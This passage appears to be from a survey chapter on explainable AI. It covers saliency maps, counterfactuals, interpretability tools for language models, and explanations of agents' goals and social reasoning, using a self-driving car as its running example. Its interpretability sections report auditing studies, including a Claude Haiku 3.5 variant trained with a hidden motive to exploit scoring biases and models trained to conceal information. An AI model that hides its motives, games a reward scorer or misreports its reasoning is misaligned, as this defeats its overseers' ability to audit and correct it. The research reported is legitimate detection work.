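
A saliency map is an attribution for images. The simplest kind colours each pixel according to the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. If the bicycle's frame is highlighted, small changes there would affect the score. The map does not show whether the network treats the frame as part of a bicycle, or whether the frame counts as evidence for or against a pedestrian.

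Later versions produced sharper pictures, but sharpness turned out to be a poor sign of quality. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change substantially under this test. Plain gradient maps did, but those from guided backpropagation, known for its crisp outlines, hardly changed. Guided backpropagation worked much like an edge detector, so it could have shown a passenger a neat outline of the bicycle even if the network had learned nothing.

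Randomising the weights has since become a common first check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the result also depends on the task, because in some pictures the relevant object is the only thing any map could highlight. Passing the check is weak evidence in any case, because it shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, and such a map can still mislead.

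### Searching for a different outcome

Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wrote this as an optimisation problem. Given an input $x$, a model $f$ and a desired output $y'$, the software looks for an $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

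The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The software raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose the detector missed a person because it had only the shape cue, with a score of 0.30. The search would find "The car would have detected you if it had also registered your motion," which is easy to understand and gives the person something to check. The successful detection has two equally short explanations, since losing either cue would have prevented it, and the formula does not determine which one to give. The result also depends heavily on how the search measures distance. If the search can alter individual pixels, it may find a pattern of faint noise that flips the detector's result but looks like nothing to a person. That explanation would be true of the model but useless to almost everyone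 outside the engineering team.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how a model's output for one case changes as one feature varies across its range and the others stay fixed. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2015) introduced these curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* because the usual plot averages over many cases and can hide opposite effects. For instance, a slower pace might raise the car's predicted probability that people facing it will give way but lower it for people looking at their phones, so the average could be flat.

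ICE curves suit the car's give-way prediction because "How slowly would I have had to walk?" is about a single quantity. But a curve cannot show what happens when two features change together, and holding the rest fixed can again produce impossible cases, such as a person who walks briskly without changing position. Whether a change in the prediction changes what the car does depends on goals and priorities in other parts of the software.

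### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin thinks researchers should mostly stop explaining opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones.

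Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS did on data from a Florida county. She argued that such cases are common, because when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

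The pedestrian example supports her view. The table of four scores is itself an interpretable model, and it shows more clearly than the Shapley values do that the detector needs both cues.

The trouble is that cues such as "shape" stand for whatever a neural network extracts from millions of pixels, and nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises people in street scenes as well as a deep network does. Rudin's evidence was strongest for tables of meaningful quantities like age and number of offences. For images, she pointed to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, so that a bird's classification is explained as "this wing looks like that wing". Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) replied in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that a network can represent two image patches as similar even when they don't look alike to a person.

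For the car, it is sensible to split the job between two models. A neural network can recognise the objects, and a readable model can use a few measurements, such as pace and distance from the lane, to predict who will give way. The engineers would have to check that the readable model predicts as well as an opaque one. If it does, there is little reason to use the opaque model and explain its predictions afterwards.

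Rudin's argument is hardest to defend for language, because no interpretable model comes close to a large language model at conversation or programming. Researchers who want to understand large language models have therefore had to study their internal workings.

### Features and circuits inside language models

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations and updates them layer by layer. A single number in the list rarely has an obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is meant to fix this by learning a large dictionary of features and rebuilding each activation from only a few of them. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, such as recipes. The features show which concepts are present at some point in the computation, though the dictionary may have gaps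 and the labels need interpretation.

An attribution graph also shows how the features affect each other. Researchers build it with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate one part of a layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes replacing the original parts with transcoders and adding an error term for whatever the transcoders get wrong. The result behaves exactly like the original model, but only on the prompt being studied. Researchers then freeze the model's non-linear parts at their values for that prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that take images as well as text, says this makes each feature's input an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. Researchers then prune the weak links, and human experts interpret what remains. *ADAG* (2026) automates the interpretation by grouping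 related features and writing a description of each group.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used such a graph to investigate a puzzling failure. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The graph showed that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output.

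That is a good reactive explanation, and a contrastive one, since it accounts for 491 rather than 492. But it takes a lot of resources to produce and covers only one prompt. The error term stands for computation that nobody has interpreted, so a graph with large errors leaves much of the behaviour unexplained.

### Putting activations into words

Newer methods produce text directly, which makes them attractive for a system that has to talk to people. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presented the simplest of these, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026. For each layer, the lens measures how a small change in the activations affects the words the model goes on to produce, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applying this average to a new activation gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say. While one model counted to five, the list included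 "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to accept these activations as input, using about a million training examples. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. When a model gave hints about a word but never said it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

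However, the wording of a question can bias the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their own oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points, and that the oracles sometimes gave made-up reasons with complete confidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

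Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without being asked a question about them. One copy of the model writes a short description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. After training, the autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

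Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited known biases in the scoring system used in training, which led to odd habits like putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, auditors using the method succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the motive. Even the best auditors failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the model had been built for the test.

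The descriptions also contain many false details. According to one, a text included the words "Wearing my white jacket", but it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over specifics, especially themes that recur at several neighbouring tokens. To test a description from when Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed its rabbit references to mouse ones, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

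### Can a reader tell a true description from a false one?

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that good rebuilding does not guarantee a true description. For example, if the first copy always wrote "bicycle" instead of "pedestrian" and the second copy always swapped it back, the rebuilding score would stay the same, but the description would mislead human readers.

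Denamganaï then tested how much the descriptions help. For 96 conversations with one model and 93 with another, a generator wrote a true account of each conversation and several equally fluent alternatives with one or two false claims. A language model judge had to rank the true account first. Scores were scaled so that 0% matches the judge's result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other when given the descriptions, and 92% to 100% with the transcript. A judge could tell from the descriptions which conversation they came from, but could seldom rule out a plausible falsehood about it.

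These descriptions are arguably unnecessary when a transcript exists, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript could not settle. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could detect the hint's influence, but the written descriptions never mentioned the hint. This matters for anyone building an explainer, because reactive explanations are meant to answer questions like "Did this cause your answer?" Here, a probe trained for one known question currently works better than a fluent description, and asking the model itself raises separate doubts about whether its reports are true.

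### The argument over what to study

The large laboratories have become less ambitious about understanding whole networks. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they could measure progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic a year later, towards catching and tracing bad behaviour in current models. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves far more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so investigators can learn less from its text.

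Researchers at Goodfire are more hopeful. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a language model's own neurons are sparse and predictable enough to describe concisely, so researchers need not learn a separate dictionary of features. Cammarata proposes the broader claim in the title of *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as a working hypothesis. In an early image classifier, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense to researchers. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret.

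If this holds up, it would weaken the premise, shared by Rudin and most of her critics, that a high-performing neural network is a black box. An engineer could then interpret the car's recognition network directly, without a second model whose errors also need explaining. The engineer would still have to change the neuron that seems to represent the bicycle and run the detector again, because a neuron can be easy to describe yet have no effect on the score.

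## Explaining goals, priorities, beliefs and memory

The hypothetical car detected the person with the bicycle and predicted that the person would give way. A more cautious car could have made the same detection and prediction but slowed down, so the explanation must also cover this car's goal and how it weighed safety against progress. The methods for explaining perception don't provide this. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that feature attribution may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves a long-term objective.

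### Reading reasons from a BDI agent's log

A BDI agent chooses from a library of plans that programmers wrote for it. In AgentSpeak, a language for such agents, each plan has a trigger and a context guard. The trigger is the event that the plan responds to, and the guard is a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan.

Suppose a person approaching the lane triggers two plans in the car, one to continue if the person is giving way and one to slow down if not. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari use plans like these and a record of the agent's execution to answer questions of the form "Why X rather than Y?" Here, the answer would be that the car could not use the plan to slow down because it believed the person was giving way. A programmer can check this by changing the belief and running the agent again.

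A log usually contains far more reasons than people want in an explanation. Developers of a training simulation with virtual firefighters addressed this by arranging each character's goals, plans and actions in a tree. To explain an action, the software moves up the tree towards the main goal and collects the goals and beliefs along the way. For example, a firefighter uses foam because he has no water, believes there is a fire and wants to handle the incident. The trainee already knows about the incident and the fire, so the software mentions only the lack of water.

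Interrupted plans are harder to explain. If a firefighter goes to a house to put out a fire, sees a victim and starts a rescue, the explanation "I went there to put out the fire" is true but suggests that he still hasn't noticed the victim. The log therefore has to record when goals changed as well as what they were.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues add "valuings" to beliefs and desires. Valuings are preferences, such as arriving late rather than braking hard, that explain a choice between two plans that would both achieve the goal. In a survey reported in Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, participants were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings.

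All this takes a lot of work to build. Someone has to write every goal, plan and guard by hand, and detailed logging can slow the program down. Some agent languages keep the reasons for choosing a plan inside the interpreter, where an explainer can't access them, so programmers have to add code to record them. Hand-written plans suit tasks that experts can describe step by step. For many other tasks, developers prefer to let the agent learn, so its reasons aren't written down.

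### Why one fixed reward explains so little

A reinforcement learning agent usually has a single reward function, which its designers chose. If someone asks why it did something, the true answer is always that it expected that action to earn the most reward.

The number behind that answer is often a Q-value. $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Telling a passenger that continuing had a Q-value of 6 would be accurate, but it would be useless to them as an explanation.

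Such an agent may not even have a goal. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz argue that an agent without a model of its environment essentially learns a habit, because it never predicts the effects of its actions. A car controlled by such an agent might keep right near an exit only because this earned reward in training. The explanation "I was heading for my exit" would then describe its designers' goal rather than its own.

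### Turning Q-values into chances of success

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) looked for a number that a non-expert could understand. In one task, a simulated robot had to cross several rooms to reach a table without leaving through an exit. They contrasted an explanation using a Q-value of -0.181 with one using a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. They calculated such probabilities in three ways.

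The simplest method is to record every action the agent takes in each state, then divide the number of times an action was part of a successful attempt by the number of times the agent took it in that state. This needs a lot of memory. The counts also include the agent's clumsy early attempts, so the result partly reflects how training went.

The agent can instead learn the probability alongside the Q-values. After each step it updates its estimate $P$:

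$$P(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow P(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[\varphi_{t+1} + P(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - P(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\varphi$ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. There is no discount factor, so a distant success counts as much as a near one.

The cheapest method calculates a figure from the Q-value alone. If the only reward is $R$ on reaching the goal, an agent $n$ steps away has a Q-value of about $R\gamma^n$, so the Q-value reveals the distance. Cruz and colleagues rescale this as

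$$\hat{P} = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\right)$$

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. The term $\sigma$ allows for randomness in the results of actions.

This figure matched the counted frequencies closely in their experiments, but it isn't really a probability. For a robot that never fails, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0$, the formula gives an 89% chance of success five steps from the goal and 54% at 20 steps, although the robot is certain to arrive in both cases. A developer could use the figure to rank actions, but shouldn't let a robot present it to a user as its chance of success. The risk of misleading users is greater because people like such figures. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which non-experts rated explanations based on the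 probability of success above those based on Q-values.

### Splitting the car's reward

Reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, so it can show what the agent gave up, which a probability of success doesn't. Suppose the car scores its two options on progress and safety, where higher scores are better.

| Option | Progress | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | -4 |
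| Slow down | 6 | -1 |

The -4 already takes into account the prediction that the person would give way, which belongs to the social level. If $w$ is the weight that the car gives to safety, the totals are

$$\text{continue: } 10 - 4w \qquad\qquad \text{slow down: } 6 - w$$

At a weight of 1, continuing scores higher, 6 to 5. At a weight of 2, slowing down scores higher, 4 to 2. The totals are equal when $10 - 4w = 6 - w$, which gives $w = 4/3$.

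The car could give an engineer this contrastive explanation: "I continued rather than slowing down because I expected to gain 4 points of progress and lose 3 points of safety, which was worth it at my safety weight of 1. I would have slowed down if the weight had been above 4/3." A passenger might hear, "Slowing down would have been safer, but it would have taken more time, and my settings favoured saving time." This isn't reassuring, but it lets the passenger see what they could object to.

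The explanation is true only if the car chooses by comparing these totals. If a neural network picks the manoeuvre and other software calculates the totals afterwards, the explanation may describe a decision procedure that the car never used.

The switch at 4/3 also depends on the four scores staying the same. Each score depends on how the car will drive after this decision, and a permanently higher safety weight would change that. The figure therefore applies only to raising the safety weight for this one choice. To find out what a generally more cautious car would have done, engineers would have to recalculate the scores, and perhaps retrain the car.

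The meaning of the safety weight also depends on the scale of the safety scores. If engineers halved every safety score and doubled the weight, the car would behave exactly as before, so a weight of 1 doesn't mean that safety matters as much as progress. To understand the trade-off, a person has to know what a point of safety stands for, such as a certain risk of injury. The designers have to supply that information, along with their reason for choosing a weight of 1.

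### Competing objectives, habits and sub-goals

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate during training as well. It usually produces a set of policies, none of which can improve on one objective without getting worse on another. The user chooses a policy by setting priorities, and an explainer can compare it with neighbouring policies.

But comparing scores doesn't show which behaviour produces the trade-off. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) investigated this by leaving behaviours out. They recorded a trained agent at several priority settings, cut the recordings into short segments and grouped similar ones. They then trained one imitator on all the recordings and others on the recordings with one group missing.

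One agent controlled a simulated running robot that had to balance speed against saving energy. With equal priorities, leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Leaving out a group of longer strides lowered speed by 29% and raised energy saving by 11%. This is decent evidence that the hops save energy but reduce speed. However, even with no group left out, the imitator was about 10% worse than the original agent on speed, so the results may not apply exactly to that agent. When speed had three quarters of the weight, leaving out any single group changed the scores by less than 5%.

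People also ask about habits, such as "Why do you keep driving past people who are waiting to cross?" In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour as a pattern of actions over many episodes and measure it as a number. For the car, this could be the share of encounters with pedestrians in which it doesn't slow down. The question then becomes why that number is high. They suggest how three existing methods could be adapted to answer it, but haven't implemented any of them.

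Sub-goals can also help explain an agent's actions. An agent may learn to break a journey into stages, such as getting into the right lane and then taking the exit. If its choice of action depends on the current stage, an explainer can report that stage and the larger goal it serves. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz found many methods for learning sub-goals, but none that used the agent's current sub-goal to explain its behaviour to a user.

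### The Causal XRL Framework

Their proposed Causal XRL Framework (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning) shows how all these reasons could fit together. They adapted it from the psychologists Böhm and Pfister's model of how ordinary people explain behaviour. The table gives each node, its counterpart in that model, its level of explanation and an example from the car.

| Node | Counterpart in lay explanation | Level | Car example |
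|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Features of the person or object | Reactive | The person with the bicycle slowed down |
| Event | Uncontrolled event | Social | The person stopped short of the lane |
| Expectation | Lasting trait or attitude | Cultural | People expect a car with right of way to continue |
| Disposition | Temporary state, such as fear | Disposition | The safety weight was 1 |
| Goal | Goal | Disposition | Reach the exit |
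| Action | Intentional action | Reactive | Keep the same speed |
| Outcome | Outcome | Reactive | The car passed and nobody was hurt |

The nodes form causal paths. The agent's perceptions and others' expectations of it shape its disposition. Its disposition determines its goal, which leads to an action and then an outcome. An event outside the agent's control can cause an outcome directly or change the agent's disposition first. An explanation need not give the whole path. Someone explaining their scratched hands could describe being clumsy, tripping, fearing injury and reaching out to break the fall, but would probably just say "I tripped."

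Most agents do not need the full framework. If an agent has one preset goal and no model of outside events, only perception, action and outcome remain, with perception linked directly to action. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz call this the simplified framework, which provides only reactive explanations. They found that it covered most existing research.

The framework is useful for seeing which kinds of reasons a system could give, but some of its nodes fit awkwardly. It replaces Böhm and Pfister's lasting traits with other people's expectations of the agent. But a person or a car can be cautious by nature, whatever others expect. If the car's weighting of safety never changes, it is more like a trait than a temporary state, and the framework has no obvious place for it.

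The paths also do not guarantee that an explanation is true. They come from research on how people talk about causes, and Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz acknowledge that such explanations may leave out part of the real causal sequence.

### Looking into an agent's imagined future

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. This partly answers the objection about habits, because the agent does represent the effects of its actions.

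Wenninghoff's *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* presents a prototype built on DreamerV3, an agent with a world model. When a developer asks about an action, the policy chooses the next action and the world model predicts the result. These steps repeat until the predicted sequence reaches a goal, which shows the developer where the agent seems to be heading. The predicted images are small and blurry, and if the agent circles back to its starting point in the sequence, that place may have changed.

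A deeper problem with calling this path the agent's plan is that the agent doesn't use it to choose its actions. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined futures, but when it acts, the policy selects each action from the current situation without simulating what comes next. The path is a forecast of what the agent will do, which may still be accurate and help a developer spot a wrong goal.

DreamerV3's memory is similarly hard to explain because the agent compresses what it has seen into a list of numbers that it updates at every step. It has no separate entry for a belief such as "the stove is behind me" that an engineer could read or edit, whereas a BDI agent would. DreamerV3's imagined images show only indirectly what it has retained.

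Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, used DreamerV3 to show what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do what the user wanted. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from a state and an action. They trained a second model to predict the state that should have come before the desired action and result, and the explanation is a picture of that earlier state.

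In a test of the pictures, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world. In each of four scenarios, somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 participants also saw pictures of what the agent had expected at each snapshot. Participants then chose the object and what had happened to it from lists, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. Those who saw the agent's expectations were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others.

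The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% identified with the pictures and 3% without them. The researchers had trained the agents in a kitchen that never changed, so that any change would confuse them. A more robust agent may fail for reasons that are harder to show in a picture. The backward model predicts only what usually precedes an action, so a developer should run the policy on the imagined state to see whether it makes the desired choice.

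Forward models cannot always answer questions such as "What would have happened if you had slowed down?" *Counterfactual World Models* proved in November 2026 that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer this by itself if a hidden disturbance affected the result, even with more data or a larger model. The paper corrects for this by starting with the observed result, adding the model's prediction for the alternative action, and subtracting its prediction for the action actually taken.

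For example, suppose the model predicts that the car will travel 42 metres in three seconds if it continues and 33 metres if it slows down. The car continues, but travels only 40 metres because of a slight slope that isn't in the model. The corrected estimate for slowing down is $40 + (33 - 42) = 31$ metres. In four simulators, the correction raised the share of variation that the estimates explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method can fail where a small difference has an abrupt effect, so it is least dependable for estimating whether the car would still have hit someone, which is what people most want to know after a crash.

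### Putting the reasons into words

Users may not know which of these methods suits their question. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers several of them through a conversational interface with five language-model agents. One chooses a method, another explains the result, and the other three write, check and debug any code needed.

TalkToAgent was applied to a reinforcement learning agent that controls the pumps of four connected water tanks to keep two of them at target levels. To explain the agent's priorities, TalkToAgent splits the reward into a part for each target and simulates what happens next. In one case, this showed that the agent worked on the second tank's level first and then improved both.

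Users can also ask about other strategies in ordinary language. If someone asks for more "conservative" control, TalkToAgent simulates pumps that change more gradually. When the level in the first tank briefly moved the wrong way, Kim and colleagues asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The simulation showed that this would fix the problem in the first tank but worsen it in the second, which is a good reason for the agent's original choice.

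With GPT-4.1, the system assigned 97.5% of 90 test queries to the right method. This figure doesn't measure how many of the final explanations were right. Kim and colleagues judged some examples themselves and did not run a user study. The method also relies on a simulator, and many real systems don't have an accurate one.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) gave language models the state, action and feature attributions of agents in two physics simulations, had them explain each choice, and evaluated the explanations. Models that only reasoned step by step often made logical errors. Having larger models criticise and revise their explanations improved logical soundness by an average of 23% and agreement with the attributions by 17%. Fine-tuning smaller models improved the same measures by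 58% and 52% respectively. Because the second measure compares explanations with the attributions, an explanation that repeats a misleading attribution could still get a perfect score.

### Language-model agents

In many newer agents, a program repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the action it chooses, and reports the result back. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a function from a prompt to an answer, which can serve as an agent's policy. Apart from random variation, everything that determines the agent's action at a given step must therefore be in the prompt or the model's weights.

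A language model's prompt often contains instructions, a plan that the model wrote earlier and notes from a memory file. These are in plain language, so they look like the beliefs and goals of a BDI agent. But nothing forces the model to follow its plan or use its notes, whereas a BDI agent can't use a plan whose guard is false.

Suppose that a language-model agent chose the car's route and took the city road rather than the motorway. Its memory file contains the line "The passenger dislikes motorways." This seems to explain the choice, and the agent would probably offer it as the reason. An engineer can check in several steps:

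1. Confirm from the log that the line was in the prompt when the agent chose the route. A note that stayed on the disk can't have affected the choice.
2. Rerun the decision many times with the line and many times without it, keeping everything else the same.
3. Reverse the line, so that the passenger likes motorways, and see whether the choice moves the other way.
4. Reword the line without changing its meaning, and separately delete an unrelated line. Neither change should make much difference.

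If the agent takes the city road in 90 of 100 runs with the line and in 30 of 100 without it, the line made that choice much more likely. If the agent still takes the city road in 88 runs without the line, the line had little effect on its own, however well it seems to fit.

Even then, the line may matter. If the instructions also tell the agent to avoid motorways, either sentence might be enough to make it take the city road, in which case deleting only one would change nothing. The engineer has to try all four combinations of keeping and deleting the two sentences, as with the detector's two cues. The results describe how the agent tends to choose in this situation, but they can't settle whether the line made the difference on the original run, because the agent might have taken the city road without it.

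Written plans need a similar test. A summary that the agent writes after acting can't have caused the action, and even reasoning written beforehand may not reflect how the agent chose the action. To test a plan, an engineer can stop the agent halfway, replace "city road" with "motorway" in the plan and see whether the later steps follow the new version.

Some dispositions leave no written record. For example, the hidden motive in Anthropic's test version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was in the model's weights. An engineer could edit every instruction, plan and note given to such a model without finding the reason for its behaviour, and would honestly have to report that none of these records explain it.

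## Explaining how other people and social rules shaped a decision

The car's safety score of -4 for continuing depended on a prediction that the person with the bicycle would give way. An engineer could run LIME on the software that made this prediction and find that it relied mostly on where the person was looking, but that would still be a reactive explanation. A social explanation also has to cover how the prediction affected the car's decision.

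In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues found plenty of research on predicting pedestrians' behaviour, recognising emotions and modelling users, including some that used LIME to explain the predictions, but much less on how such predictions changed an agent's behaviour. Some BDI researchers had built agents that inferred another agent's mental state and explained how this changed their own behaviour. But these agents relied on a known list of the other agent's possible mental states, and no such list exists for pedestrians.

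### Ways of modelling other people

The most direct approach is to train a model on recordings of pedestrians to predict who will cross. These predictions may be enough for a car to drive, but they are not enough for a social explanation.

Goal inference starts from a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal $g$, the software estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to behave in the observed way, $o$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the goal:

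$$P(g \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(o \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

IGP2, a planner for self-driving cars, infers other drivers' goals by assuming that they act rationally. In one test, IGP2's car has to give way before turning right, and a vehicle on its left stops. Stopping would be irrational if that driver were going straight on, but rational if the driver wanted to turn left and was waiting for oncoming traffic, so IGP2's car can enter the road early. The inferred goal can also help explain the car's decision.

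*Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023) describes a way to explain why a system inferred a particular goal from someone's behaviour. It uses the weight of evidence, a logarithmic measure of how strongly an observation favours one goal over another. This suits contrastive questions such as "Why did you think I was giving way rather than crossing?"

People often have more than one goal. The person with the bicycle presumably wants to cross the road and avoid being hit. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that existing methods for explaining agents by their purposes assume a single goal or pick the most probable ones. Montese's method uses recordings of a vehicle to estimate how likely it is, from its present situation, to do something desirable, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The method treats a high probability as an intention. However, the probability may be high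 because the vehicle's choices favour that result or because the road makes it easy, and Montese is still working on separating the two.

A third approach is to simulate what would happen if the other people behaved differently. It is the most useful of the three for social explanations because the simulation can include the car's response.

### Rewinding the scene

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a system called CEMA to explain IGP2's decisions. CEMA rewinds the scene to before the action in question and simulates 100 ways the scene might have continued. Other vehicles' goals and routes vary between simulations according to IGP2's predictions, adjusted slightly so that unlikely behaviour also appears.

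CEMA then calculates two kinds of cause. To find the car's purpose, it compares the average rewards, such as the time taken to reach the destination, in simulations with and without the action. To find the influence of other vehicles, it fits a simple statistical model that shows which of their movements tend to occur with the action.

In the test with the stopped vehicle, CEMA explained that the car had not given way because stopping would have taken longer. Asked how the car had determined that it would not cause a collision, CEMA cited the other vehicle, which was turning left and had stopped. Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA's causes agreed with experts' explanations in all four driving scenarios. CEMA still found the main causes when they added more vehicles, up to 20 in one scenario.

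They also asked 200 people to rate CEMA's explanations and the best of a set written by other participants. CEMA's scored at least as well. Trust in self-driving cars rose slightly after people read the explanations but remained low, and several participants said they wanted the cars to drive more cautiously. That is understandable, because a clear explanation of how a car saved time by relying on a guess about another driver's intentions also shows that the car took a risk.

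CEMA needs a simulator that predicts how everyone will respond, and the researchers coded each question by hand. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed procedure with a language model that chooses which simulations to run. In this system, AXIS, the model can add or remove a vehicle, make one act differently, or query what one was doing at a given time. It drafts an explanation after each simulation and can continue for up to ten rounds.

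When asked why a car had changed lanes, for example, one model gave the results of two simulations. The car stayed in its lane when the vehicle beside it did not cut in, and also when that vehicle was absent. These results are much better evidence of why the car changed lanes than a plausible story about the original scene.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with an expert's. AXIS raised the average score of every model by 0.23 to 0.64 points. But the researchers reported the AXIS round that Claude 3.5 scored highest, so some of the gain may come from having several attempts.

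The evaluator also used the explanations to predict the car's goal, and its accuracy on this task did not affect which round was chosen. That accuracy rose by 14 to 23 percentage points for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. Predictions of the car's next action improved for two models and got worse for three. The standard errors are around ten points, so the results for any single model are inconclusive. No human judged the explanations.

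Both systems mainly change what other road users do. Engineers could remove the person with the bicycle from the simulation to learn whether the person's presence mattered. To learn whether the car's belief about the person mattered, they would have to leave the person in place and change the belief.

### How a look changed the decision

Suppose that, from the person's slowing pace, the car puts the probability that the person will give way at 0.75. The person then looks towards the car. In the car's model, 60% of people who give way look first, compared with 20% of those who don't. Bayes' rule gives

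$$P(\text{gives way} \mid \text{look}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.45}{0.50} = 0.9$$

The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. The look is three times as common among people who give way as among people who don't, so it multiplies the odds of giving way by three, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1.

The car assigns a cost of 40 to a collision. A 10% chance that the person will not give way therefore costs 4 points of safety, which is the score used earlier. Continuing is worth $10 - 4 = 6$ in total, and slowing down is worth 5. If $p$ is the probability that the person gives way, the car continues only when

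$$10 - 40(1-p) > 5$$

so $p$ must be above 0.875. The table shows what the car would do with other evidence.

| What the car registers | Belief that the person gives way | Value of continuing | Value of slowing down | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
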